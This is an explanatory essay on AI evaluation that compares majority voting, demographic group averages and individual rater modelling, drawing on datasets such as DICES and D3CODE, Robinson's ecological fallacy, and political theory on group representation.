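# Group Averages, Individuals and Stereotyping in AI Evaluation

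## How human judgements are collected, averaged and sorted by group

In AI evaluation, a group average is the mean judgement of the human raters who share a demographic category, such as the percentage of women who call a chatbot's reply unsafe or the mean offensiveness score that raters in Brazil give a comment. Evaluators report group averages because raters disagree, partly by age, race and country, and an overall average mostly reflects whoever makes up most of the pool. Readers can easily mistake a group average for a fact about each member, which can easily lead to stereotyping.

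### From one label to many

Companies and research teams recruit people, called annotators or raters, to judge texts, images or model outputs. Annotators may answer yes or no (is this reply safe?) or pick a point on a scale (how offensive is this comment, from one to five?). Developers use the answers to train models towards outputs that people approve of. Evaluators use them as the standard for scoring a finished model or an automatic filter.

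For a long time, researchers usually collected a handful of answers per item, often three to five, and kept only the most common one. Their reasons were mostly practical. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, note that machine-learning methods often require a clean split between positive and negative examples, and that preserving variation among raters takes money and labour. Majority vote also fitted how researchers judged quality. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, describe how researchers treated agreement among annotators as the sign of good data, and ran pilot studies and training rounds until agreement rose. This assumes that the task has a right answer and that a rater who disagrees with the others has made a mistake. The assumption is fine for labelling parts of speech. Pei and Jurgens themselves took the majority answer for a reading-comprehension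 task.

When raters disagree about whether something is offensive, there may be no fact that the dissenting rater has missed. A majority vote gives the same label whether five raters split three to two or all agree, and a group that supplies one rater in ten can be outvoted every time without the labels showing it. The label can also depend on whose judgement is counted. Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority judgement of a diverse crowd with that of in-house safety experts on 350 chatbot conversations, and the two disagreed on 34 percent of them. In 30 percent the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe, while in only 4 percent it was the other way round. The comparison doesn't settle who was right, but it does make it hard to treat either label as the correct one.

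The remedy is largely to keep one row for every pairing of a rater with an item, containing the answer, an anonymous number for the rater, and whatever the rater disclosed about age, gender, race and so on. Anyone can then compute the majority vote, the average for women or for women over fifty, or look up one person's whole record. Nobody can recover these averages or individual records from the majority label alone. Older datasets rarely include enough information to do this. Pei and Jurgens cite a review of 63 collections of offensive language, of which only 12 gave detailed information about their annotators.

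### Three datasets that researchers keep reusing

Much of the evidence on group averages rests on three public datasets from 2023 and 2024.

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Ratings per item | Recorded about each rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, larger set | 990 chatbot conversations | 173 in the US and India | 60–70 | country, gender, race or ethnicity, age |
| DICES, smaller set | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 in the US, 104 after quality checks | 104 after quality checks | gender, race or ethnicity, age |
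| D3CODE | 4,554 English social media comments | 4,309 in 21 countries | at least 24 | region, country, gender, age, socio-economic status, moral values |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness part | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 in the US | 8.7 on average | gender, race, age, occupation, education |

DICES contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. People tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer in exchanges of up to five turns, and raters then judged its last reply. They answered 16 questions in the smaller set and 24 in the larger, on harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's verdict on the conversation was recorded as unsafe. By this rule, just over 60 percent of the ratings in the smaller set were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure. Every rater in that set judged every conversation, which is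 rare and lets researchers compare any two groups on the same material. But the groups are small, with 25 white raters, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. If one multiracial rater changes her mind about a conversation, her group's figure moves by almost eight percentage points.

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited people in eight world regions and asked each of them to rate 40 items on a five-point scale, from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language and half relied on their own. Afterwards everyone filled in a 36-statement questionnaire measuring their attachment to care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. The questionnaire is the dataset's most useful feature because it lets researchers compare ratings by people's values as well as by region. Davani,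 Díaz and colleagues included it because, they warn, efforts to diversify rater pools often reduce the differences between annotators to demographics. The design guaranteed only three raters per region for each comment, so a regional average for a single comment may reflect just three people. Every participant also reported a high level of English, so "Latin America" here means fluent English speakers in Latin America who belong to an online survey panel.

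POPQUORN covers four tasks: rating the offensiveness of comments, rating the politeness of emails, rewriting emails to sound more polite, and answering questions about a passage. It contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people, whom Pei and Jurgens drew to match the US population by sex, age and race. With fewer than nine ratings per comment, many comments have no rater from a given small group. Pei and Jurgens therefore estimate group differences across the whole collection, using a regression that allows for some comments being more offensive than others. The estimates describe a group's general tendency, not how it rates any one comment.

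All three teams chose material likely to divide raters. The DICES conversations are adversarial by design. Half of the D3CODE comments come from the range where earlier raters had disagreed, and another 40 percent mention a gender, a sexual orientation or a religion. Pei and Jurgens weighted their sample towards borderline comments, where they expected raters' backgrounds to matter most. Raters probably disagree less over ordinary text, so the size of a gap in these datasets is not a reliable estimate of the gap in everyday chatbot use.

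The material is also getting old. The D3CODE comments come from collections released in 2018 and 2019, and the DICES conversations involve a chatbot older than ChatGPT. Researchers still use the datasets. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) chose POPQUORN because its makers had gathered it specifically to study how annotators' characteristics affect their labels. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their experiments on all three datasets, which have enough ratings per item to estimate how a broad pool of people judges each text. Age matters less here than it would in a test of what models can do, since the question is how people differ from one another. But what offends people changes, and a gap measured in 2023 may have closed or widened since.

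### Three kinds of pluralism

Once evaluators have kept the disagreement, they need to decide what a model should do with it. Pluralism in evaluation means representing reasonable disagreement among people rather than removing it as noise, as older practice did. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three versions of this aim and illustrate them with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

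Overton pluralism requires the model to cover the range of views that people actually hold, regardless of how many people hold each one. A good answer would set out the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for keeping current access.

Under steerable pluralism, the model should follow a stated perspective. If the user says to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model should reason from that priority throughout.

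Distributional pluralism asks the model to match the shares of a population. If 50 percent of residents want broad expansion, 30 percent want exemptions and 20 percent want no change, then the model's answers over many runs should divide in about those proportions. In symbols,

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x for the reference group g, and the right side is the share of humans in g who give that answer.

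These aims require different kinds of rating data. Covering the range of views requires evidence that people hold each one. Matching shares requires measured proportions, for the whole population or for each group, which datasets like the three above are meant to supply. Following a perspective is straightforward when someone has spelled it out as a value. When the perspective is only a demographic label ("answer as a woman over sixty would"), the model has to fill in the content itself, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that it may rely on stereotypes instead of the observed preferences of people in the group.

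### Robinson and the ecological fallacy

The worry about drawing conclusions about individuals from group data is much older than AI. In 1950, Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* criticised fellow sociologists for correlating percentages across cities or states and treating the result as a fact about individuals. They did this because they often had figures only for areas. Robinson called these correlations ecological and used the 1930 US census to show how misleading they could be as evidence about individuals.

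His most striking case was foreign birth and illiteracy. Of the 13.2 million foreign-born residents aged ten and over, about 10 percent could not read and write; of the 84 million native-born, about 3 percent could not. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy among individuals was accordingly positive, at +0.118. Across the states it was −0.526, and across the nine large census divisions −0.619. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. Anyone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were the better readers. (A check of his data in 2011 put the state correlation at −0.46, which leaves the argument where it was.)

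Robinson also explained why this happens. A state's two percentages give the totals of a table: how many residents are foreign-born, how many are illiterate. They leave open how many are both, and many different populations fit the same totals. He then derived the exact relation between the correlations:

r_e = [ r − √(1 − η_X²) · √(1 − η_Y²) · r_w ] / (η_X · η_Y)

Here r_e is the correlation across areas, r is the correlation among all individuals, and r_w is the average correlation among individuals within an area. The terms η_X and η_Y measure how strongly each property clusters by area. r_e could equal r only if the two properties were at least as strongly correlated within areas as in the whole country, and Robinson thought real data almost never meet this condition.

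He did not use the phrase "ecological fallacy", which now means inferring something about individuals from a fact about their groups. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) reproduces a passage in which the statisticians Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer credit the name to Selvin in 1958 and note that E. L. Thorndike had published on the same error in 1939.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, applied the idea of the ecological fallacy to raters. They write that white annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but it does not follow that every white annotator is. The parallel with Robinson is looser than the shared name suggests. Robinson correlated two properties across places, and his state figures gave an association in the wrong direction. That can't happen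 with a rater dataset, which has a row for each person, because the gap between two group averages is itself the association between membership and judgement among those raters. The risk is that someone who sees only the published average, or a model that receives only the group label, may treat a finding about the group as a finding about a particular person.

### One reply, two groups

Suppose that raters from two groups, A and B, read the same chatbot reply and say whether it is offensive. In group A 55 percent say yes, and in group B 45 percent. Because the question is a plain yes or no, the group average and the share who said yes are the same number. Someone might take any of these claims away from the result:

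- Raters in A called this reply offensive more often than raters in B.
- This particular member of A finds the reply offensive, or would if she read it.
- People in A are by nature quick to take offence.

Only the claim about the two averages follows from the data, and only for the raters who took part. Extending it to everyone in A requires a sample that resembles A. The claim about a particular member does not follow, because 45 percent of A's raters said no, and knowing that she belongs to A shifts the odds of her answer only slightly. The claim about nature is even less justified, because the ratings record what people answered, not why. The gap might come from the subject of the reply, from things that have happened to people in A, or from which members of A sign up to rate text for money, and a different reply could reverse it.

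Stereotyping, in the broad sense, is characterising a group as a whole or judging a person by group membership. This definition leaves open whether stereotyping is wrong. Essentialism is the belief that members of a social group share a fixed inner nature that explains how they think and act. The claim about the particular member is stereotyping, and the claim about nature is both stereotyping and essentialist. The claim about averages is harder to classify. It is true, but "A takes more offence than B" is already close to characterising a group as a whole, and people who accept all the statistics still disagree about whether evaluators should publish it.

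Some argue that evaluators should publish results for each demographic group, because a single overall figure mostly reflects the views of the largest group. Others argue that evaluators should model each rater individually from that rater's own answers, because a demographic label explains so little of what a person thinks. Still others object that sorting people by demographic label encourages stereotyping and essentialism, however carefully the statistician words the results.

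## The case for reporting group averages

Supporters of group averages argue that every evaluation reflects somebody's judgement, and that an evaluator who publishes only an overall figure has chosen whose judgement to use without saying so. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, ask whose labels an algorithm should learn to copy, and hold that developers have a responsibility to answer openly. On this view, a breakdown by group discloses whose judgement the result reflects, and readers can see how the result might have differed if other people had done more of the rating, without needing a theory about what the members of a group are like.

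### Whom a majority vote favours

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that majority voting is a main source of demographic discrimination in annotation, and that it typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. Treating agreement as a sign of good data gives researchers a reason to drop raters who disagree with the majority. Munir and colleagues also cite a finding that 42 percent of experiments excluded minorities even earlier, while preparing the data, by dropping categories with few members.

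The review groups papers by theme and does not combine effect sizes, so it is good evidence that the worry is widespread and weaker evidence about how large the effect is or who benefits. *Jury Learning*, one of the two studies it cites for the white male default, reports more mixed figures. Gordon and colleagues trained a standard classifier on combined toxicity ratings from a pool that was 74 percent white, then compared its predictions with individual raters' scores on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.87 points for white raters, 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. It was larger for men (0.94) than for women (0.86). The pooled model clearly fitted some groups better than others, and it fitted Black raters worst, but it did not favour men.

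Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied disagreement in HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. Among the disputed posts in the test set, 42.6 percent were split only between hate speech and offensive. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the disagreement, because crowdworkers who chose different labels often relied on the same words. Each had highlighted the words that decided their label, and in 58 percent of the pairs who disagreed, at least half of the words marked by either person were marked by both. Some of these pairs marked exactly the same words.

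Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a small language model, BERT, on the majority labels. It matched the majority label on 80 percent of the posts where the crowdworkers had agreed and on 58 percent where they had not, a difference that can't be seen in the overall score of 69 percent. Training on the proportions of votes made no significant difference. A version that learned to imitate 106 crowdworkers separately and then averaged the results did slightly worse on the disputed posts, at 54.5 percent. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers have to fix the problem when they collect ratings, because no training method recovered the information lost in the majority vote. I would put less weight on this than they do, because the scores count only the majority label as right, and on about 30 percent of the disputed posts the models gave the same label as a crowdworker who had been outvoted.

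The "minority" in the paper's title refers to whichever of a post's three raters was outvoted. HateXplain has no information on the crowdworkers' backgrounds, so the study cannot show that any demographic group is outvoted more often than another. A two-to-one split may also just mean that one rater misread the post, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training a model on one group's feedback

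Whose ratings a developer uses also affects the finished model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person scored five chatbot answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that participants would see a wide range of bad ones. All participants rated answers from the same pool of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, which rules out different topics as the reason the groups differed.

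Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven language models on feedback from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time.

| Groups compared | How their ratings differed | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|
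| Women and men | Men rated answers 18% less toxic | Toxicity 0.035 lower after women's feedback |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher after liberals' feedback |
| White and Black participants | Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher after white participants' feedback |

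The percentages come from a regression on ordered answers, which normally yields odds, so the gaps on the five-point scale are probably smaller than they sound. The trained models differ by three to five percentage points.

Black participants gave the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower on it. One possible reason is that generous ratings leave less for training to correct. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, the judge, applies a standard of emotional awareness closer to that of the white and liberal participants. Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, which assumes the judge's standard is correct. Their experiment supports the claim that changing the raters changes the model, but it can't show that one group's feedback produces a better model than another's.

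They also pooled everyone's ratings and compared ways of handling disagreement. Relative to the untrained models, toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each answer, by 0.158 with a majority vote, and by only 0.039 when they kept just the answers on which all raters agreed. The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is roughly twice as large as the gaps between demographic groups. This is a good argument against majority voting but a weaker one for group averages, because a plain average over all participants did almost as well as keeping every rating and used no group labels.

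### Testing whether a group agrees with itself

Supporters also argue that a group average is an estimate about a population, and that evaluators can present it as only that. People who learn a country's median age don't conclude that everyone there is that age.

An evaluator can even check whether a label marks out a shared pattern of judgement before reporting an average for it. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a test that works as follows:

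1. Measure how much the members of a group agree with one another across all the items. This is the in-group cohesion, C_I.
2. Measure how much they agree with the raters outside the group. This is the cross-group cohesion, C_X.
3. Divide one by the other to get the group association index, GAI = C_I / C_X.
4. Shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters at random, leaving everyone's answers where they are, and calculate the figures again. Repeat this many times and count how often a random "group" produces a value as extreme as the real one.

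An index of 1 means members agree with one another about as much as they agree with outsiders. A higher index means they agree more among themselves, and a lower one means they agree more with outsiders. The division matters because high agreement inside a group may only show that the task was easy for everybody. The shuffling matters because the usual significance tests assume that answers are independent, which they are not when each rater judges many items.

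For agreement within a group, Prabhakaran and colleagues mainly use Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed between pairs of raters and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. For agreement across groups they use a similar measure that pairs each member with outsiders.

On the smaller DICES set, neither age nor gender alone gave a significant index. Latine raters scored 1.14. White raters as a whole scored 0.91, but white men scored 1.26 and white women 0.75. The white men's score was high largely because they called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe. Asian women scored 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders considerably more than with one another. There were only nine white men and nine Asian women, and of these indices only the white men's remained significant after correcting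 for multiple tests.

The pattern was different for the social media comments in D3CODE. Raters in Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22) agreed more among themselves than with others, while the index for the "Sinosphere", the region of Chinese cultural influence, was almost exactly 1. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using such results to decide which kinds of diversity to prioritise when recruiting raters for a task. The results support the case for group averages, since raters who share a label do sometimes tend to answer alike. But the useful labels vary from task to task, so a fixed list of demographic columns will include some that mean little. Agreement is also low in absolute terms even where the index is high, with an alpha of only 0.24 for Latine women, the most cohesive group in DICES.

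### Choosing who sits on the panel

Jury learning lets a developer choose whose judgments a classifier follows. Gordon and colleagues built it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280 whose backgrounds were recorded. They trained a model to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. The model combines information about the text, the person's past ratings and the groups the person belongs to.

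The developer then describes what kind of person should fill each seat on a jury, which usually has twelve. One seat might be for a woman, or for a Black woman with conservative politics. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score and averages the scores within each jury. Its verdict is the median of those 100 averages, so a few unusual juries have little effect on it. The developer also sees how many of the juries would have decided the other way, and where each juror falls within the range of opinion in their group.

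Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose juries and could analyse 16 of them. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times their share of the original pool, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times theirs. On average, the juries reversed 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the original raters more than the rest. There is no independent standard for judging whether these reversals were improvements.

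Another of their results complicates the case for groups, because most of the improvement in predicting people's scores came from knowing the individual. The standard classifier's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.90 points on average. A version that knew only each person's demographic groups was off by 0.81, and the full version, which also knew the person's own past ratings, was off by 0.61. Gordon and colleagues chose to model individuals because, they write, treating each group as a single voice would promote an ecological fallacy. They concede that a single verdict from a jury can still encourage it. Jury learning uses groups to allocate the seats on a jury, but it predicts each juror's vote individually.

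Later researchers have used the idea more than the software. Munir and colleagues cite the 14 percent figure as evidence that a verdict depends on who takes part, and recommend that platforms replace majority voting with systems that preserve disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues call a jury-style readout the natural next test of their findings, but HateXplain lacks the demographic information that test would need. Ali and colleagues choose raters at an earlier stage, where the choice affects the language model itself.

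### Mansbridge and Young on group representation

Talk of juries and voices comes from politics, where theorists have long argued about whether the members of a group should be the ones to represent it. They call this descriptive representation. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge answered with a "contingent yes". She counts essentialism among the costs, since the claim that women should represent women can suggest that all women share some nature that no man has. She thinks the costs most worth paying in four contexts:

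- Members of the group distrust outsiders and communicate better with one of their own.
- The group's interests are "uncrystallized", which roughly means that parties and candidates have not yet taken positions on them.
- The group has a history of political subordination, so people doubt that its members are able to rule.
- Members of the group see the government as having little legitimacy.

In *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge gives childcare, sexual harassment and Black maternal health as issues that were uncrystallized before more women and Black politicians held office. She also welcomes work that emphasises shared experience over visible characteristics. A legislator who smokes, for example, may oppose cigarette taxes and so represent smokers without thinking of it that way. In *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015), she names a further drawback, that citizens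 may focus on legislators' backgrounds instead of their ability and desire to promote good policies.

By her argument, AI evaluators would report group averages for some tasks and not for others. Many harms from chatbots are uncrystallized, meaning that the people who write the rating questions don't yet know what to ask about, and an unexpected gap between groups may be the first sign that they have missed something. For a task like checking the grammar of a translation, group averages would probably not be useful enough to justify the risk of essentialism. Leaving the groups out has a drawback too. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes*, from a later symposium on Mansbridge's article, describes scholars as caught between essentialising women and reinforcing male dominance. Similarly, if an evaluator drops group averages for fear of stereotyping, some group still dominates the pooled average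 that is published.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young (2000) takes groups seriously but rejects essentialism, the idea that a group consists of people who share some essential attribute. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, she defines groups by relations instead. Before the British began to conquer New Zealand, she writes, nobody thought of the Maori as a group. The islanders belonged to dozens or hundreds of groups, and came to see themselves as alike only by contrast with the English.

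Young thinks that the groups most important to justice are structural. Their members occupy similar positions in the arrangements that govern work, housing, family life and authority, and those positions affect what they are likely to experience and know. But a position does not fix anyone's identity. Of two people who grow up poor, one may become a militant trade unionist and the other may set out to join the upper class. A defender of group averages needs a view close to Young's. If position shapes experience but leaves identity open, groups should differ somewhat in their average ratings and the members of each group should also differ from one another, and the rater studies find both.

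### Is a rater pool a social group?

Young's own distinction between social groups and aggregates is a problem for the comparison. Outsiders create an aggregate by sorting people according to some attribute, as an insurance company does with smokers, and the people in it have no particular relation to one another. The 22 Latine raters in DICES look like an aggregate, since researchers grouped them by a column in a spreadsheet. The raters over fifty from the Sinosphere, who had the highest index of any group in GRASP (2.23), look even more like one, since probably few people would describe themselves that way.

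Raters also do very little of what makes representation valuable to either theorist. Nobody elects them or can hold them to account. Mansbridge's representatives talk to their constituents and deliberate with colleagues. Young's citizens have to justify their claims to people in other positions, and she thinks this exchange produces objective judgement. She says explicitly that objective judgement is not just a sum of different viewpoints, which is roughly what a table of group averages provides. Jury learning doesn't supply the missing exchange. Gordon and colleagues say that they did not try to reproduce the deliberation of real juries, and a simulated juror cannot change her mind when another juror makes a good point.

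Although *The Consensus Trap* strongly criticises majority voting, it does not endorse demographic categories. Munir and colleagues say that using age, gender and race as a stand-in for expertise flattens people's identities. They would prefer that raters explain their judgements and hold structured discussions when they disagree.

The best reply is to treat raters as a sample and drop the claim that they represent anybody. The raters may be an aggregate, but the group they come from exists whether or not they have ever met. Employers, landlords and the police may treat Black Americans differently from white Americans even if none of the people involved know one another, and this is the kind of structural position Young has in mind. A survey of tenants can be good evidence about tenants even though the respondents never meet. Similarly, Black raters' judgments can be evidence of how Black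 Americans tend to judge an AI's reply, provided that the sample resembles that population.

Evidence of this kind can show people in a dominant position that their own view is partial, which is one of the roles Young gives to people who speak from different positions. Suppose a safety team has passed a reply as harmless and then learns that most of the Black raters called it unsafe. The team now has a reason to ask why. The average can't explain their ratings, because a score from one to five contains none of the knowledge Young values, which is people's knowledge of how institutions work and how a policy would affect them.

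Because this argument treats raters as a sample, it works best for categories such as race, gender, class and disability, where there is an independent account of how society treats the people in them. It gives much less support to reporting an average for a subgroup that researchers found by trying combinations of demographic variables until one gave a statistically significant result. A company that collects ratings from Black participants can publish their average, but it can't say that it consulted Black users unless it lets some of them discuss the product and influence what happens to it.

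## The case for modelling individuals instead of groups

Supporters of individual modelling argue that because every rating comes from one person, a system meant to respect disagreement should learn from what each person has said. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, call this aim individualistic alignment and present it as the maximal version of pluralism. They object that sorting people into predefined categories hides the differences within each category and risks stereotyping its members.

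*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can to some extent choose their values but not the country they are born in. It may therefore be fairer to represent someone by values she endorses on reflection than by a group she never chose to join. Modelling individuals is also practical, because an evaluator can combine individual predictions, like individual ratings, into results for any group.

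### How a model learns one person's judgements

A model that predicts ratings usually has a shared part, the encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and an output layer, which turns those numbers into an answer. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave every annotator a separate output layer. In symbols,

p_j(y | x) = g_j(f(x)),

where f is the shared encoder, g_j is the layer belonging to annotator j, and the left side is the probability that j gives answer y to text x. A rating by annotator j adjusts j's layer and the encoder and leaves everyone else's layer alone. The encoder therefore learns about language from all the ratings, while each output layer learns one person's habits. On hate speech and emotion tasks, this design predicted individual annotators better than earlier methods did, and it still matched a standard classifier at predicting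 the majority vote.

Other researchers represent each annotator by a learned vector, a short list of numbers that goes into the network along with the text. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit that person's ratings. Another option, partial pooling, lets a model learn about one annotator from others who rate similarly. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that partial pooling did best in early work that treated annotators as related tasks.

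With a large language model, developers can put a person's past ratings in the prompt. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes a system that won a contest on predicting disagreement this way, using a model further trained to learn better from such examples. One task was to predict whether a particular person would call an online exchange ironic. The system was wrong 28.9 percent of the time with about 16 of the person's ratings in the prompt, and 30.5 percent with only one. Keeping the ratings but removing the person's demographics raised the error from 28.9 to 29.5 percent. On a sarcasm task, removing the demographics made no difference. These gains are modest, since always guessing the most frequent answer on the irony task gave an error of 31.6 percent.

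### A rater's number against a rater's demographics

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group labels improve a model that already has a layer for each person. They used 5,002 raters and 22,360 comments from the toxicity dataset used in jury learning. They inserted an extra layer for each group between the encoder and the personal layers, so that all women, for example, shared one. They did this separately for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. Because an extra layer might help merely by making the network larger, they also built a control version that assigned raters to groups at random.

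The group layers produced no significant gain. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the score for women's ratings was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random groups. For men's ratings it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. This experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because it used a small language model and looked at one attribute at a time. Every version was also trained on each person's own ratings, so the result shows that a group label adds little when a model already has those ratings, but not how much it helps without them.

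In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) dealt with both limits. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American raters judged 21,632 texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, from the text plus an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or from all of these together. They tested the model on new texts rated by people in the training data, and separately on ratings by people who were not in it.

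| Information added to the text | Raters seen in training | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and education | Small, consistent gain | Almost no gain |
| Rater's number | Much larger gain | Almost no gain |
| Both | About the same as the number alone | Almost no gain |

Demographics helped little because the model mostly used the four facts to identify individual raters, instead of learning about groups in a way that would carry over to new members. Orlikowski and colleagues found this by comparing raters with rare and common profiles. In the offensiveness data, only one rater was a college-educated Black man in his sixties, whereas 17 were college-educated white women in their fifties. The demographics helped considerably for raters with a unique profile, and hardly at all for raters who shared theirs with many others. Orlikowski and colleagues concede that people with rare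 profiles might also have had experiences that shape their ratings more strongly, but they think this less likely, since an arbitrary number worked even better.

On texts that divided the raters, the models given each rater's identifying number also came closest to the actual spread of answers. This bears on the criticism that group labels hide individual differences, because a model that gives every woman in her fifties the same prediction can't reproduce the differences among them.

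Not all the evidence favours modelling individuals. *Beyond Demographics* cites work by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and raters' ID numbers made them worse. The raters in *Beyond Demographics* itself all live in the United States, and its texts were mostly general. Race might matter more for texts about race.

A common objection to individual models, based on the right-hand column of the table, is that they reveal little about people nobody has asked. A rater's number is useless until that rater has rated something. Defenders can reply that the demographic label did no better, so this test gives no reason to go back to groups. Members of a group differ so much that the label is a weak guide to any one of them. If a developer wants to know what a new person thinks, it makes sense to ask that person a few questions.

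### Writing down a person's values

Value profiles are one way to use those few answers. Sorensen and colleagues give a language model, the encoder, some of a person's past ratings and ask it for a short description of the values that would explain them. For toxicity, a profile might mention a high tolerance for offensive language, or sensitivity to potential harm. A second model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new text and predicts the person's rating. Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder on half the raters and tested it on the other half. A new person needs to supply only some ratings for the encoder, in some cases just two, and neither model has to be retrained.

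They measured how much a description of a rater helps by comparing prediction errors:

I = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, D)

Here H(Y | X) is the average error when the decoder receives only the text X, and H(Y | X, D) is the average error when it also receives a description D of the rater. The error grows as the decoder assigns less probability to Y, the answer the rater chose. D can be a set of demographics, a list of past ratings or a value profile. Dividing the figure for profiles by the figure for past ratings gives the share of useful information that remains when the encoder turns ratings into a few sentences.

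Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets and put most weight on the four large ones, where profiles kept over 70 percent of the information. Profiles were also more useful than the full set of demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of American political opinion, where party and ideology predict a great deal. However, one of the four large datasets has no individual raters, because Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in it as a person. The best predictions also generally came from giving the decoder both a profile and demographics, so the demographics were not entirely redundant.

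Unlike a learned vector, a written profile is something the person it describes can read. If it wrongly says that she tolerates profanity, for example, she can correct it. To check that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean, Sorensen and colleagues showed another model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked which belonged together. It matched them correctly 80 to 96 percent of the time. No people took part in this check, and Sorensen and colleagues list asking people whether their profiles represent them well as future work.

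The same readability makes the privacy problem easy to see. Somebody who agreed to rate some chatbot replies may not want a company to keep a paragraph about her moral outlook. The encoder's paragraph may also be false, because several sets of values can produce the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write their own profiles, for example through an interview, so that they decide what to disclose. Using only demographics doesn't avoid the privacy problem. *Beyond Demographics* found that age, gender, race and education were often enough to single out one rater in a dataset that contained no names.

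### How much does a person have to say?

Critics also object that individual models need a lot of information from each person. Jiang and colleagues tested this with the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about topics such as religion, politics and trust. They turned the answers of 93,279 people into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". Language models then predicted which statements a person would choose on questions for which they had not seen that person's answers. The figures below are for 800 people, with the answers grouped broadly by direction.

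| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, told only demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, told 50 of the person's other answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, told 200 of the person's other answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the people most similar to this one | 73.7% |

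GPT-4o predicted a person's survey answers about as well from a list of demographic facts as from fifty of that person's other answers, which is a problem for the case for modelling individuals. The list was unusually detailed, with up to 31 statements, and the survey spans more than 70 countries, so a label such as nationality was more informative than it would be in a pool of American raters. Adding demographics to the person's answers did not significantly improve the predictions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also did no better than guessing the most common answer worldwide, but this probably reflects its own weakness more than any limit on what the answers reveal. A much smaller model that Jiang and colleagues trained on the survey reached 73.6 percent accuracy.

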